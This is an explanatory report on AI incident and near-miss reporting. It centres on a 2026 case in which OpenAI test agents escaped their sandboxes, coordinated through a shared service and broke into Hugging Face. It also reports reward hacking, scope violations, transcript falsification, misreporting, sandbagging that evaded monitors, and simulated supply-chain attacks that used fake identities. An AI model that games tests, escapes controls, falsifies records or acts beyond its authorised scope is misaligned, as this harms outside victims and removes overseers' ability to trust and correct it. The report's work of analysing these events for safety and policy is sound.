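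One argument for keeping elicited results out of near-miss counts is that they are stress tests. Suppose testers give a model an impossible task in a sandbox with a deliberate gap that leads only to a dummy network, and the model tries to escape through the gap in 15 of 1,000 runs. An engineer whose relief valve sticks on a test bench records a failed test, not a near miss, because there was no tank to endanger. On this argument, the 15 escape attempts are also failed tests. Testers could also double the number of attempts by doubling the number of runs, so counting them as near misses would make developers look more dangerous for testing more thoroughly.

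The reply is that the test shows what the model would do if a barrier were absent. This is true, and it is why the result belongs in a risk estimate even though it is not a near miss. Suppose that a similar temptation arises in 1 of every 10,000 ordinary runs, that the model tries to escape in 15 of every 1,000 such cases, and that a real sandbox fails to stop 1 attempt in 50. (All of these numbers are invented.) The chance of an escape in any one run is then

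1/10,000 × 15/1,000 × 1/50 = 3 in 100 million.

At this rate, a billion runs a year would produce 30 escapes, compared with 1,500 without the sandbox. The test gives only the middle number, and the other two are just as important. The last number, the sandbox's failure rate, may also be too low, since a model trying to get out may look for the sandbox's weak points. The federal guidance tells developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.

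Whether a test result counts as a near miss depends on whether similar situations ever arise without being staged. Critics can fairly object that scenarios such as the blackmail test are contrived and that a rate measured under extreme pressure is weak evidence about ordinary use, but some contrived situations do arise by accident. Opus 4.6 broke its target, failed to exit and found an open internet connection, which left it with an impossible task and a gap in its sandbox that no tester had planned. Intended barriers were also missing in all four of the attacks that Anthropic disclosed in July and September.

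A staged test can also produce a real near miss. Suppose the gap that testers planted in the sandbox led to the real internet by mistake, and a monitor stopped the model as it was leaving. The danger would have been real, so the event would count as a control near miss, provided that the testers had not told the model to escape. To classify such a case, an investigator needs to know where the gap led and what instructions the model had, neither of which can be learned from the number of escape attempts.

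Elicited results also can't replace records of unplanned events, because testers only find the behaviour they think to look for. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude models had tried to contact the police when asked to do something that might be illegal. O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models* suggested that no one had yet seen this outside research. A Claude model did contact the police the following year, but it was not reporting a crime by its user. Anthropic's reading of the transcript is that the model was making up example text to fill in a form.

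## AI behaviours that could serve as precursors

A behaviour is useful as a leading indicator only if it can lead to serious accidents and becomes more common or more severe before they happen. A model that sends the police an invented tip may just be careless, and the event alone gives little idea of whether worse will follow. The main candidate behaviours are reward hacking, acting outside the authorised scope, tampering with monitors or logs, misreporting, unsanctioned coordination among agents, and deliberate underperformance on tests. At least five of the six appeared when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

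### The Hugging Face attack

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. Each agent had its own sandbox with no direct internet connection, but all of them could download software through a shared service called Artifactory. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, and others on a research model that the company never intended to release.

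According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with unintentionally impossible tasks. On the evening of 8 July, one of these agents used Artifactory to leave a message asking for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had exchanged over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what happened.

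The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they expected the scorer to read their transcripts, the records of their reasoning and actions, and to fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw, so hundreds of them looked for ways to fake a legitimate solution or interfere with the scoring. About 700 later joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, but OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the incident that they were looking for solutions online. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the transcript check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

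From 11 to 13 July, the agents exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems and used login credentials that people had accidentally published. This allowed them to run commands on 41 worker processes on its servers and copy four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July and connected it to the break-in the next day.

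### Reward hacking

The agents were trying to get a passing score without doing the task, which is reward hacking. Reward hacking during training can lead to a serious accident, because a model rewarded for exploiting flaws in its environment may learn to look for them, and in a later task the flaw may be in a sandbox.

OpenAI found examples of the first step when it reviewed the training of the models behind the attack. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way into the place where the original was stored, copied the library and received a reward. Another agent had to save a social media post with a particular time, but the page had no way to set the time. The agent gained full control of the machine, changed the machine's time and was also rewarded.

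People or other AI models measure reward hacking by reading transcripts and looking for shortcuts that break the rules of the task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, did this for cybersecurity tasks with clear rules and an intended solution. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1 per cent. The rates were 11.4 per cent for GPT-5.5, 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview. With 475 runs, chance can easily move a rate by 3 percentage points either way, so if the other models had about as many runs, the differences among the three OpenAI models may be due to chance.

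Reviewers also have to decide what counts as a precursor. OpenAI points out that developers sometimes want an agent to find a hidden shortcut. Most of the cheating in its training runs consisted of finding answers on public websites or in a program's version history, which is far less serious than breaking into another company. If models that cheat more on such tasks are no more likely to break through real barriers than equally capable models that cheat less, the cheating rate doesn't help predict serious accidents.

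### Acting outside the authorised scope

An agent acts outside its scope when it uses systems or permissions that its instructions don't cover. This is often already a control incident, so few further steps are needed for it to become an accident. It is also easier to measure than reward hacking, because testers can list the permitted targets and check network records for any others without judging what the agent was trying to achieve.

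In a routine AISI test that began on 25 July, the instructions listed the permitted networks and named several systems as off limits. OpenAI reports that AISI identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the test's scope. GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two, and another company's models were responsible for the rest. The test was supposed to stay within simulated networks, but AISI found that agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. AISI later investigated why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will download and trust.

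How often agents act outside their assigned task depends heavily on the test conditions. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get, rather than in the sparser research set-up. A published rate is therefore of little use without a description of the set-up, and two companies' rates are comparable only if their set-ups match.

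Small scope violations would be poor precursors if they came mostly from ambiguous instructions. Evaluators can check this by rewriting the instructions clearly and running the test again. If the small violations disappear but the serious ones continue, the two have different causes, and a count of the small ones is as uninformative as the injury rate was at Texas City.

### Tampering with records and misreporting

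Tampering means changing, deleting or disabling the records and monitors that people use to oversee an agent. It may do no damage itself, but it removes a safeguard against other harm the agent might do. The faulty instruments at the Texas City refinery had a similar effect, although nobody had broken them on purpose.

During the Hugging Face incident, agents researched how to alter their own transcripts. METR analysed about 1,300 transcripts and found that roughly 7 per cent contained successful falsifications, all of them small, such as showing a different command from the one the agent had run. This rate applies to agents that had used the message board, so it may not be typical of the tens of thousands OpenAI launched. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. It also found little evidence that the agents were trying to fool human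 reviewers rather than automated graders.

As with pilots' reports, the measured rate of tampering depends partly on how much of it people notice, so it can fall while the problem grows. Comparing each transcript with a second record that the agent can't access, such as a network log, would catch some cases that reading the transcript alone would miss. Tampering would be a weak precursor if models tampered only with automated graders and no other kind of monitor.

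An agent can also leave the records intact and give a false account of them. It might tell a user that all the tests passed when it never ran them. Operators who rely on such reports may deploy a faulty program or fail to learn that an agent has crossed a boundary. Testers can measure misreporting by comparing the agent's final summary with the log of its actions, but this works only if the log is reliable.

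In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six instances of concerning behaviour in which, according to Mother Jones, its models covered up mistakes, made up data and moved files onto the open internet. Without the total number of runs, these cases can't be turned into a rate. Comparisons between models are more useful. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that Apollo Research, an independent testing organisation, found that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model from September, falsified data much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. If misreporting predicts serious accidents, Astra should have fewer of them than Sol under comparable use. If Astra has more, either misreporting is a poor indicator or another factor outweighed it.

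### Unsanctioned coordination

Agents coordinate without permission when they share information or divide work through a channel their operator did not provide for that purpose. This undermines any safety calculation that treats agents as independent. If each of 1,000 isolated agents has a small chance of finding a flaw, most will never find it. If they can leave messages for one another, one agent that finds it can tell the others. METR found that the agents it examined achieved things together that none could have achieved alone, partly because some risked failing their own task by running experiments to help the others.

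The main message board drew 1,200 agents from a pool of tens of thousands, a participation rate of roughly 1 to 6 per cent. They had an unusually long time to work, and OpenAI found that participation could rise with the amount of reasoning an agent was allowed.

OpenAI also measured unauthorised communication throughout one of the research model's training runs. The overall rate stayed roughly flat, but the rate of more significant cases, such as sharing data that other agents should not have had, rose sharply. Someone tracking only the overall rate would have missed this rise, just as someone tracking only total incidents would have missed the doubling of chemical leaks at the hypothetical site where slips fell.

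OpenAI thinks the behaviour grew out of legitimate training in which models learn to work together through an official tool, so some of it may be harmless. One could test whether coordination makes agents more dangerous by comparing agents that found the board with agents that had the same tasks but never found it. METR's analysis doesn't allow this comparison because it covered only agents that used the board.

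### Deliberate underperformance

A model sandbags when it deliberately scores below its real ability on a test. Developers use test results to decide what safeguards a model needs. If a model hides its ability to break into computers, its developer may release it with safeguards designed for a less capable model, and an accident could follow months after the test.

Deliberate underperformance is difficult to measure because a low score can also mean that the model lacks the ability. AISI has tested ten detection methods in an auditing game, an exercise in which investigators look for a behaviour that others have hidden in a model. According to Futurum Group, adversarial tests of GPT-6 Astra found that it could strategically underperform in ways that evaded even monitors built to detect this. Futurum Group also reports that Astra writes shorter, more compressed reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol,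 which leaves monitors less text to check. The adversarial tests measured what Astra can do, so they don't show how often it underperforms in ordinary tests.

If developers retrained or prompted a suspect model in many different ways and its scores never rose, there would be little reason to think it had been deliberately underperforming. A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test, which affects every rate in this list.

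### Whether lesser misbehaviour predicts worse

One reason copied answers and break-ins may be connected is that a single tendency, such as pursuing a high score by any available means, could produce both. This common-cause hypothesis is more plausible for AI than for workplace accidents such as twisted ankles and explosions, because the same model weights generate both behaviours.

Some experiments support treating such behaviours as precursors. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, cite a 2024 study by Denison and colleagues in which language models' behaviour ranged from sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) to tampering with their own rewards. Kasneci and Kasneci caution that such results do not mean deployed models are inherently deceptive, only that good behaviour under one kind of oversight may not carry over to another. Anthropic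 reported in November 2025 that models which learned to reward hack in training also showed broader misalignment. Other researchers have studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave in unrelated situations. If these effects are common, a developer that finds reward hacking should expect misbehaviour in areas it has not tested.

Training data from before the Hugging Face attack are consistent with this pattern. OpenAI found that cheating, out-of-bounds probing of computer systems and serious unauthorised communication all became more common during training runs that contributed to the research model, which later took part in this major break-in. But OpenAI chose these runs because of what happened afterwards. The models were also becoming more capable during training, which could have increased both the lesser and the greater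 misbehaviour. These runs still need to be compared with runs in which cheating and probing rose just as much but no serious incident followed. OpenAI has reviewed millions of transcripts, so it may well have the data to do this.

The strongest association in the incident has to do with the tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, or 22 per cent, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore far more likely to come up than a solved one:

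(0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700) ≈ 47 times.

The number of apparently impossible tasks in a test is thus a promising leading indicator. OpenAI could have counted them before launching any agents in July, and no model can influence the count by hiding its reasoning. Like the dead alarm on the tank, an impossible task is a precursor even if nothing has gone wrong yet. The indicator only works in tests and training, because in ordinary use nobody has a list of which customers' requests are impossible.

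### Looking back from the attack

OpenAI's account of the months before July makes it possible to ask which earlier events were precursors and which only look like precursors now.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Connection to the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent with a blocked task tries to reach the internet through Artifactory and fails | Same service and a similar motive |
| 12–13 May | Agents begin leaving each other requests in Artifactory | The research model trained while this message board was in use |
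| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory | Same route, through a different flaw |
| 26 May | Agents in unrelated work use exposed Hugging Face credentials to set up a relay on its site | Same company, but no evidence of a direct link |
| 26 June – 4 July | Agents in an ExploitGym test take administrator control of Artifactory | Same test, and at least one agent used the research model |
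| 6 July | Three attempts to reach the internet through the rebuilt Artifactory fail | Same route, two days before agents got out |

All of these events fit the definition of a precursor, because an agent's attempt to escape its sandbox could plausibly lead to an attack on someone outside it. The May events probably also helped to cause the attack. The research model had been trained during the weeks when the first message board and the internet access existed, and OpenAI found that training had rewarded some of the behaviour involved. In July, agents running on that model built a new board in the same service.

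The relay on Hugging Face's site took place in unrelated work, and OpenAI has no evidence that it contributed to the July break-in. It still looks like the most obvious warning, because agents were misusing the future victim's platform seven weeks before the attack. In a separate event, an OpenAI model posted to public GitHub, a site for sharing code, against its instructions. Both events were signs that OpenAI's models would cross boundaries onto outside websites, but neither was a step towards the July attack unless shared training or a shared route connects them to it.

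An event also has to be recognisable as a warning before the accident. Hindsight is less of a problem here than usual, because OpenAI's staff noticed several of the events at the time. Around 26 May, an internal team observed the message board and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using Artifactory to communicate and reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some signals could have triggered an earlier response.

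OpenAI responded on 5 July, after the agents' heavy use of Artifactory had made it crash. Responders found the agents' administrator account, took the service offline, rebuilt it and closed the flaws that the agents had used. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise how significant the message board was. OpenAI resumed the cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and just after midnight on 8 July agents reached the internet again. The repair had fixed particular flaws in a barrier, but the three failed attempts on 6 July were evidence that the models still tended to look for new ones.

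It is much harder to say how many similar warnings led nowhere. Mother Jones, citing Axios, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models bypassed monitors or other safeguards, and that most are not known to have caused tangible harm. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. If only a handful of the tens of thousands preceded a serious accident, a typical incident is a very weak warning. When an agent takes over a service that thousands of other agents share, that is presumably much rarer and a stronger warning, but nobody outside the companies can check how often it has happened without causing harm.

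This also limits what can be concluded from OpenAI's claim that its current chain-of-thought monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI improved its detection of this type of behaviour after studying the incident, so it would be surprising if the system missed this incident. The claim would be more informative if OpenAI also reported how many false alarms the system produces on an ordinary day. There is no independent check on the early history either, because METR's investigation did not cover the events in training.

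The attack could itself be a precursor. One of the investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, calls it a major warning shot that might be the last one people get.

### An indicator that moved between models

In September AISI published the results of a simulated security exercise that tested whether models would attack software projects outside the exercise's scope. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra created false identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. The developers and the software were simulated, and the testers had switched off the filters that normally block such activity.

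The rise from 6.3 to 29.2 per cent looks like a clear leading indicator, since it appeared before Astra's public release and before any known harm of this kind by the model. However, Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's finding that, in the company's own test, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did.

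| Model | Cheating in AISI's cybersecurity tests | Going beyond the target in OpenAI's test | Completing a simulated supply-chain attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | – | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 48% | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 0% | 29.2% |

From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the cheating rate hardly changed, but the rate of completed attacks rose from zero to 6.3 per cent. From Sol to Astra, the result on OpenAI's scope test improved to the best possible score, while the attack rate more than quadrupled. Someone who had used either of the first two columns to predict the third would have been wrong, but three models are far too few to establish a correlation, and the tests used different tasks and instructions.

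Part of the explanation may be ability. To complete an attack, a model has to attempt it and then succeed, so

rate of completed attacks = rate of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds.

If GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each attempted an attack in 30 per cent of runs, and Sol succeeded in 21 per cent of its attempts and Astra in 97 per cent, their rates of completed attacks would be 6.3 and 29.1 per cent. These are almost exactly the observed rates, yet in this example neither model is more inclined to attack. The success rates are invented, but Astra is far more capable than Sol. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra broke through a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run and that Sol failed every time.

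Greater ability probably doesn't explain all of the increase, since AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activities in general at a higher rate than the two older models. Developers deciding what to fix need to know whether attacks increase because models are more willing or more able, even though the reason makes no difference to someone whose software is at risk. Publishing attempts and completions separately would help them tell.

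Help Net Security also reports that Astra often asked for permission before attacking, while the two older models never asked. Astra received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A company that counted requests for permission as a sign of good behaviour would have rated Astra the safest of the three, although such requests are a barrier only if a person reads them and can refuse.

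When AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. Unclear instructions therefore can't account for all of the behaviour. According to AISI, the main limitation is that the model may have recognised the simulation and acted differently because of it.

### Key risk indicators

Detecting a rise from 6.3 to 29.2 per cent can prevent accidents only if someone has to respond to it. Frontier AI risk-management frameworks, which set out how developers of the most capable models should control the dangers, therefore propose key risk indicators. For each indicator, the developer sets a threshold in advance and must take a specified action when the measurement crosses it. The threshold is set in advance because a team close to finishing a model has a strong incentive to decide that the latest number is acceptable.

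Some thresholds concern what a model can do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that Astra met the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, partly because the model found and combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system. OpenAI must therefore have safeguards against malicious users and against unauthorised actions by the model itself. Such a threshold measures how much damage a model could cause, whereas the six behaviours above relate to how likely the model is to cause it.

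After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced thresholds for behaviour as well. During reinforcement learning, the company will use the severity of a misaligned action to decide whether to contain it immediately, correct it during training or wait until the next training run. Behaviours that will trigger escalation include attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. The most severe alerts already page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that a model must now pass an alignment evaluation before the company uses it internally.

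The threshold also depends on how many runs a developer checks. Suppose a developer decides to pause training if more than 1 run in 1,000 includes a serious attempt to break through a barrier. It might check 1,000 runs and pause if at least two include such an attempt, or check 10,000 and pause if at least 11 do.

| True rate of serious attempts | Chance of a pause after checking 1,000 runs | Chance of a pause after checking 10,000 runs |
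|---|---|---|
| Half the threshold (0.5 per 1,000) | 9% | 1% |
| Twice the threshold (2 per 1,000) | 59% | 99% |

With the smaller sample, the developer would fail to detect a rate twice its own limit about four times in ten. This calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every attempt and that runs are independent, which they are not when agents share a message board.

For the most serious events, the threshold should be a single occurrence rather than a rate. A rule requiring a halt whenever agents took administrator control of a shared service could have stopped OpenAI's test after the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the attack, if responders had discovered the takeover then instead of on 5 July. The rule would also have needed a condition for restarting. OpenAI did halt its cybersecurity tests in early July, but resumed them once it had repaired the service. Agents had tried to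 get out three times on the day of the repair, so a requirement that such attempts had stopped would have kept the tests halted.

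## Rules for reporting AI incidents and near misses

OpenAI decided for itself when to stop its cybersecurity tests in July 2026 and when to restart them. Incident reporting laws give people outside a company a chance to learn of such events. By November 2025, China, South Korea, California and the European Union had adopted reporting requirements for general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim. New York's requirements take effect on 1 January 2027. The Californian, New York and European rules apply to developers of the most capable models. They require prompt reports of serious harm but very little information about near misses.

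### What developers must report

California's law, SB 53, covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), these "frontier developers" must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

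- Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changing or copying them without authority, leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A catastrophic risk is one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving, for example, a cyberattack by an unsupervised model.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
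- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

The deception clause is the only one that does not require harm, so only it could cover a near miss. The definition does not exclude events during training, testing or internal use, apart from those staged evaluations.

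New York uses the same definition but a shorter deadline. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe that it has. Because reasonable belief is enough, a company can't postpone its report by leaving the investigation unfinished. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

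The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" (Article 55, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*). The European Commission's *Recital 115*, an explanatory passage of the Act, refers to incidents caused by a model's development as well as its use, so it covers incidents caused by training and testing. Article 73 sets a separate duty for high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's draft guidance on that duty, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE* (2025), does not cover general-purpose models.

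The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) turns "without undue delay" into specific deadlines for the companies that sign it.

| | California | New York | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is at risk | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
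| Start of the clock | Discovery of the incident | Determination or reasonable belief | Awareness that the model was involved |
| Training and testing | Included, except staged tests of deception | Included, except staged tests of deception | Included |
| Near misses | Only through the deception clause | Only through the deception clause | No separate report |

The EU code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A company that reports a serious incident must include any related patterns it has found, such as data on near misses. It must also explain to the AI Office, in a Model Report, why a model's risks are acceptable, and update the report if a near miss materially undermines that explanation. The company itself judges whether a near miss has done so.

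### Applying the rules to the Hugging Face attack

Californian officials said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the state's reporting threshold, while OpenAI notified EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

The Californian answer is unsurprising given the wording of SB 53. The attack caused no known injuries, and copying four private code repositories falls far short of $1 billion in damage. The remaining clause covers deception of the developer, so an attack on another company does not satisfy it, however many agents take part. Some agents did falsify their transcripts, and the exception for staged tests would probably not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking rather than to elicit deception. But the falsifications were small and, according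 to OpenAI, did not affect the logs its monitors see. An official could reasonably conclude that this deception did not demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The EU code, by contrast, lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches and does not require injuries or a billion-dollar loss. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, so a signatory would have until 25 July to file its first report.

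None of these rules would clearly have brought the earlier warnings to an outside authority before the attack. In May OpenAI's agents reached the internet through the shared software service Artifactory, and they later took administrator control of it. No injury or major loss was reported, so the two state laws would have required a report only if the deception clause applied, and New York's law was not yet in force. Under the EU code, OpenAI would at most have had to update a Model Report. The company never intended to release the research model involved, so that model's near misses would have counted only if a model on the market was similar to it.

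An employee might have reported the escape. SB 53 protects staff who tell the state's attorney general or a federal authority that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if no incident has occurred. The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may exclude an engineer who happens to notice an escape.

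### Voluntary channels

According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the federal guidance of October 2026 creates channels for developers to report control incidents and control near misses to three federal agencies. Under the guidance, developers should also preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, analyse root causes and strengthen their controls before restarting a system. If OpenAI had followed such guidance in May, the agencies could have learned of the first escape six weeks before the attack.

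State law could make federal guidance binding on some developers. California's SB 53 allows the state's Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer may then choose to follow the federal standards instead, but if it does, failing to meet them violates state law. New York's law has a similar provision. Guidance that makes reporting voluntary would probably not qualify, because both state laws require it.

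The White House's Super Intelligence Force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm. Hoefer writes that at its first formal meeting, the Force assigned Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to work out how companies should report such incidents to the government. The process will need to specify whether a blocked escape attempt counts as an incident, or companies will give different answers.

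Developers also share information with one another through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the members' agreement covers exploitable flaws in models, threats from people trying to access or manipulate models, and dangerous capabilities. An agent that leaves its sandbox without help from an attacker does not fit neatly into any of these categories, although its ability to do so might count as a dangerous capability. The Future of Life Institute found the details of how companies use the agreement unclear.

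*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum's slides for a workshop at the US standards institute, distinguishes continuous information sharing from incident reporting, which goes mostly from companies to an authority after something has gone wrong. The Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting. It also warns against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a legal duty to report. That concern is reasonable, because engineers would probably share less with competitors if they knew a message might start a 72-hour reporting deadline.

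Anyone can submit events to public collections such as the AI Incident Database. These help researchers see what kinds of harm occur, but Wei and Heim find that they lack industry support and often omit the information needed to learn from an event. A volunteer working from news stories cannot find a near miss recorded only in a company's logs. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents through independent research and through disclosures by AI companies, their victims and government evaluators.

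### Time to detect and time to tell

A delay in reporting can have several causes, and a legal deadline affects only some of them. The developer has to detect the event, tell whoever it affected and tell the public. The false murder tip in Philadelphia and the Hugging Face attack went very differently:

| | Philadelphia tip | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 18 July | 11–13 July |
| Developer detects it | Late September | 19–20 July |
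| Affected organisation knows | Early October | By 16 July |
| Public knows | 9 October | 16 July |

Anthropic took about ten weeks to detect the tip and told the police department about a week later. The public learned of it 83 days after the event. According to Hoefer, the police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the tip. In the other case, Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in before OpenAI noticed anything in its own systems, so the victim did not depend on the developer to discover it.

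The reporting period in all three sets of rules starts after detection. Suppose an event like the Philadelphia tip had been reportable, and the developer took 70 days to detect it and then used all the time allowed. The state would receive the report after 85 days under California's rule and 73 days under New York's. New York's deadline is 80 per cent shorter, but the total wait falls by only 14 per cent. A developer that rarely checks its logs can also report an event later, without missing the deadline, than one that checks them every day.

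The EU code partly addresses detection by requiring signatories to look for serious incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to tell outsiders about any direct channels for reporting to them. These measures would help most when an outsider has noticed the event. The Philadelphia website had marked the tip as spam, so Anthropic's own records were probably the only practical way to find it.

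A company could publish its typical detection time as a leading indicator for its monitoring, since faster detection leaves less time for an event to grow into an accident. However, the figure would leave out events that nobody detected. It can also get worse as monitoring improves, because a company that starts searching old logs will find old events that raise its average detection time.

The affected organisation usually needs to know first so it can change its passwords or discard a false tip. Telling everyone at once could help attackers if the flaw has not been fixed. SB 53 does not require the developer to tell the victim, though other laws, such as those on data breaches, may. SB 53 also sets no deadline for telling the public about an individual incident. Anthropic disclosed the January 2026 attack by Claude Opus 4.6 in September. If developers gave separate dates for detection,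 notification and publication, readers could tell whether such a gap came from weak monitoring, a long investigation or a decision to wait.

### Seven proposals

GovAI recommends that policymakers in the US states and the EU do the following:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
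4. Require more reliable attribution, so that investigators can trace an action to the agent responsible.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early, candid reports by piloting safe harbours, which protect a reporter from some legal consequences.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do it and share the lessons across the industry.

Wei and Heim provide much of the evidence for judging these proposals. They compared reporting systems in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. They did not weigh the full costs and benefits of reporting for AI, and their cases are all American.

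### Candour and punishment

A company's honest report of a failure might state which safeguard failed and when engineers found out. Those details are useful for preventing the next incident but, as Hoefer notes, equally useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. This legal risk is the main objection to mandatory reporting of near misses, because a company can often keep a near miss secret.

In the nine industries, few reporting systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals call for different designs. Aviation separates them by sending pilots' reports to NASA instead of the regulator. The AI laws separate them less strictly. California's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports, but SB 53 also allows the attorney general, who alone can sue for penalties, to pass reports on to other officials. In New York, the office that receives reports also implements the law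 and must consider sending them to the attorney general. The EU's AI Office receives reports and helps supervise the companies that file them.

Enforcers should still receive some reports. Wei and Heim cite research finding that mandatory reporting of data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1 per cent, possibly by deterring unsafe practices. A reasonable division is to send reports of serious harm to an authority that can punish and reports of near misses to one that cannot. The US standards institute is better suited to receive near-miss reports than a financial regulator or an attorney general.

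An organization that isn't a regulator can also ask for reports more freely, since a regulator may worry that a large number of incidents will make it look incompetent.

GovAI's sixth recommendation, safe harbours, addresses the liability problem. In one survey of health-care providers, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery, the process by which opponents in a lawsuit obtain documents. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests but does not mention discovery. New York's law gives private parties no right to sue under it, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, but a victim may still be able to sue under other laws. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission's position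 is that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

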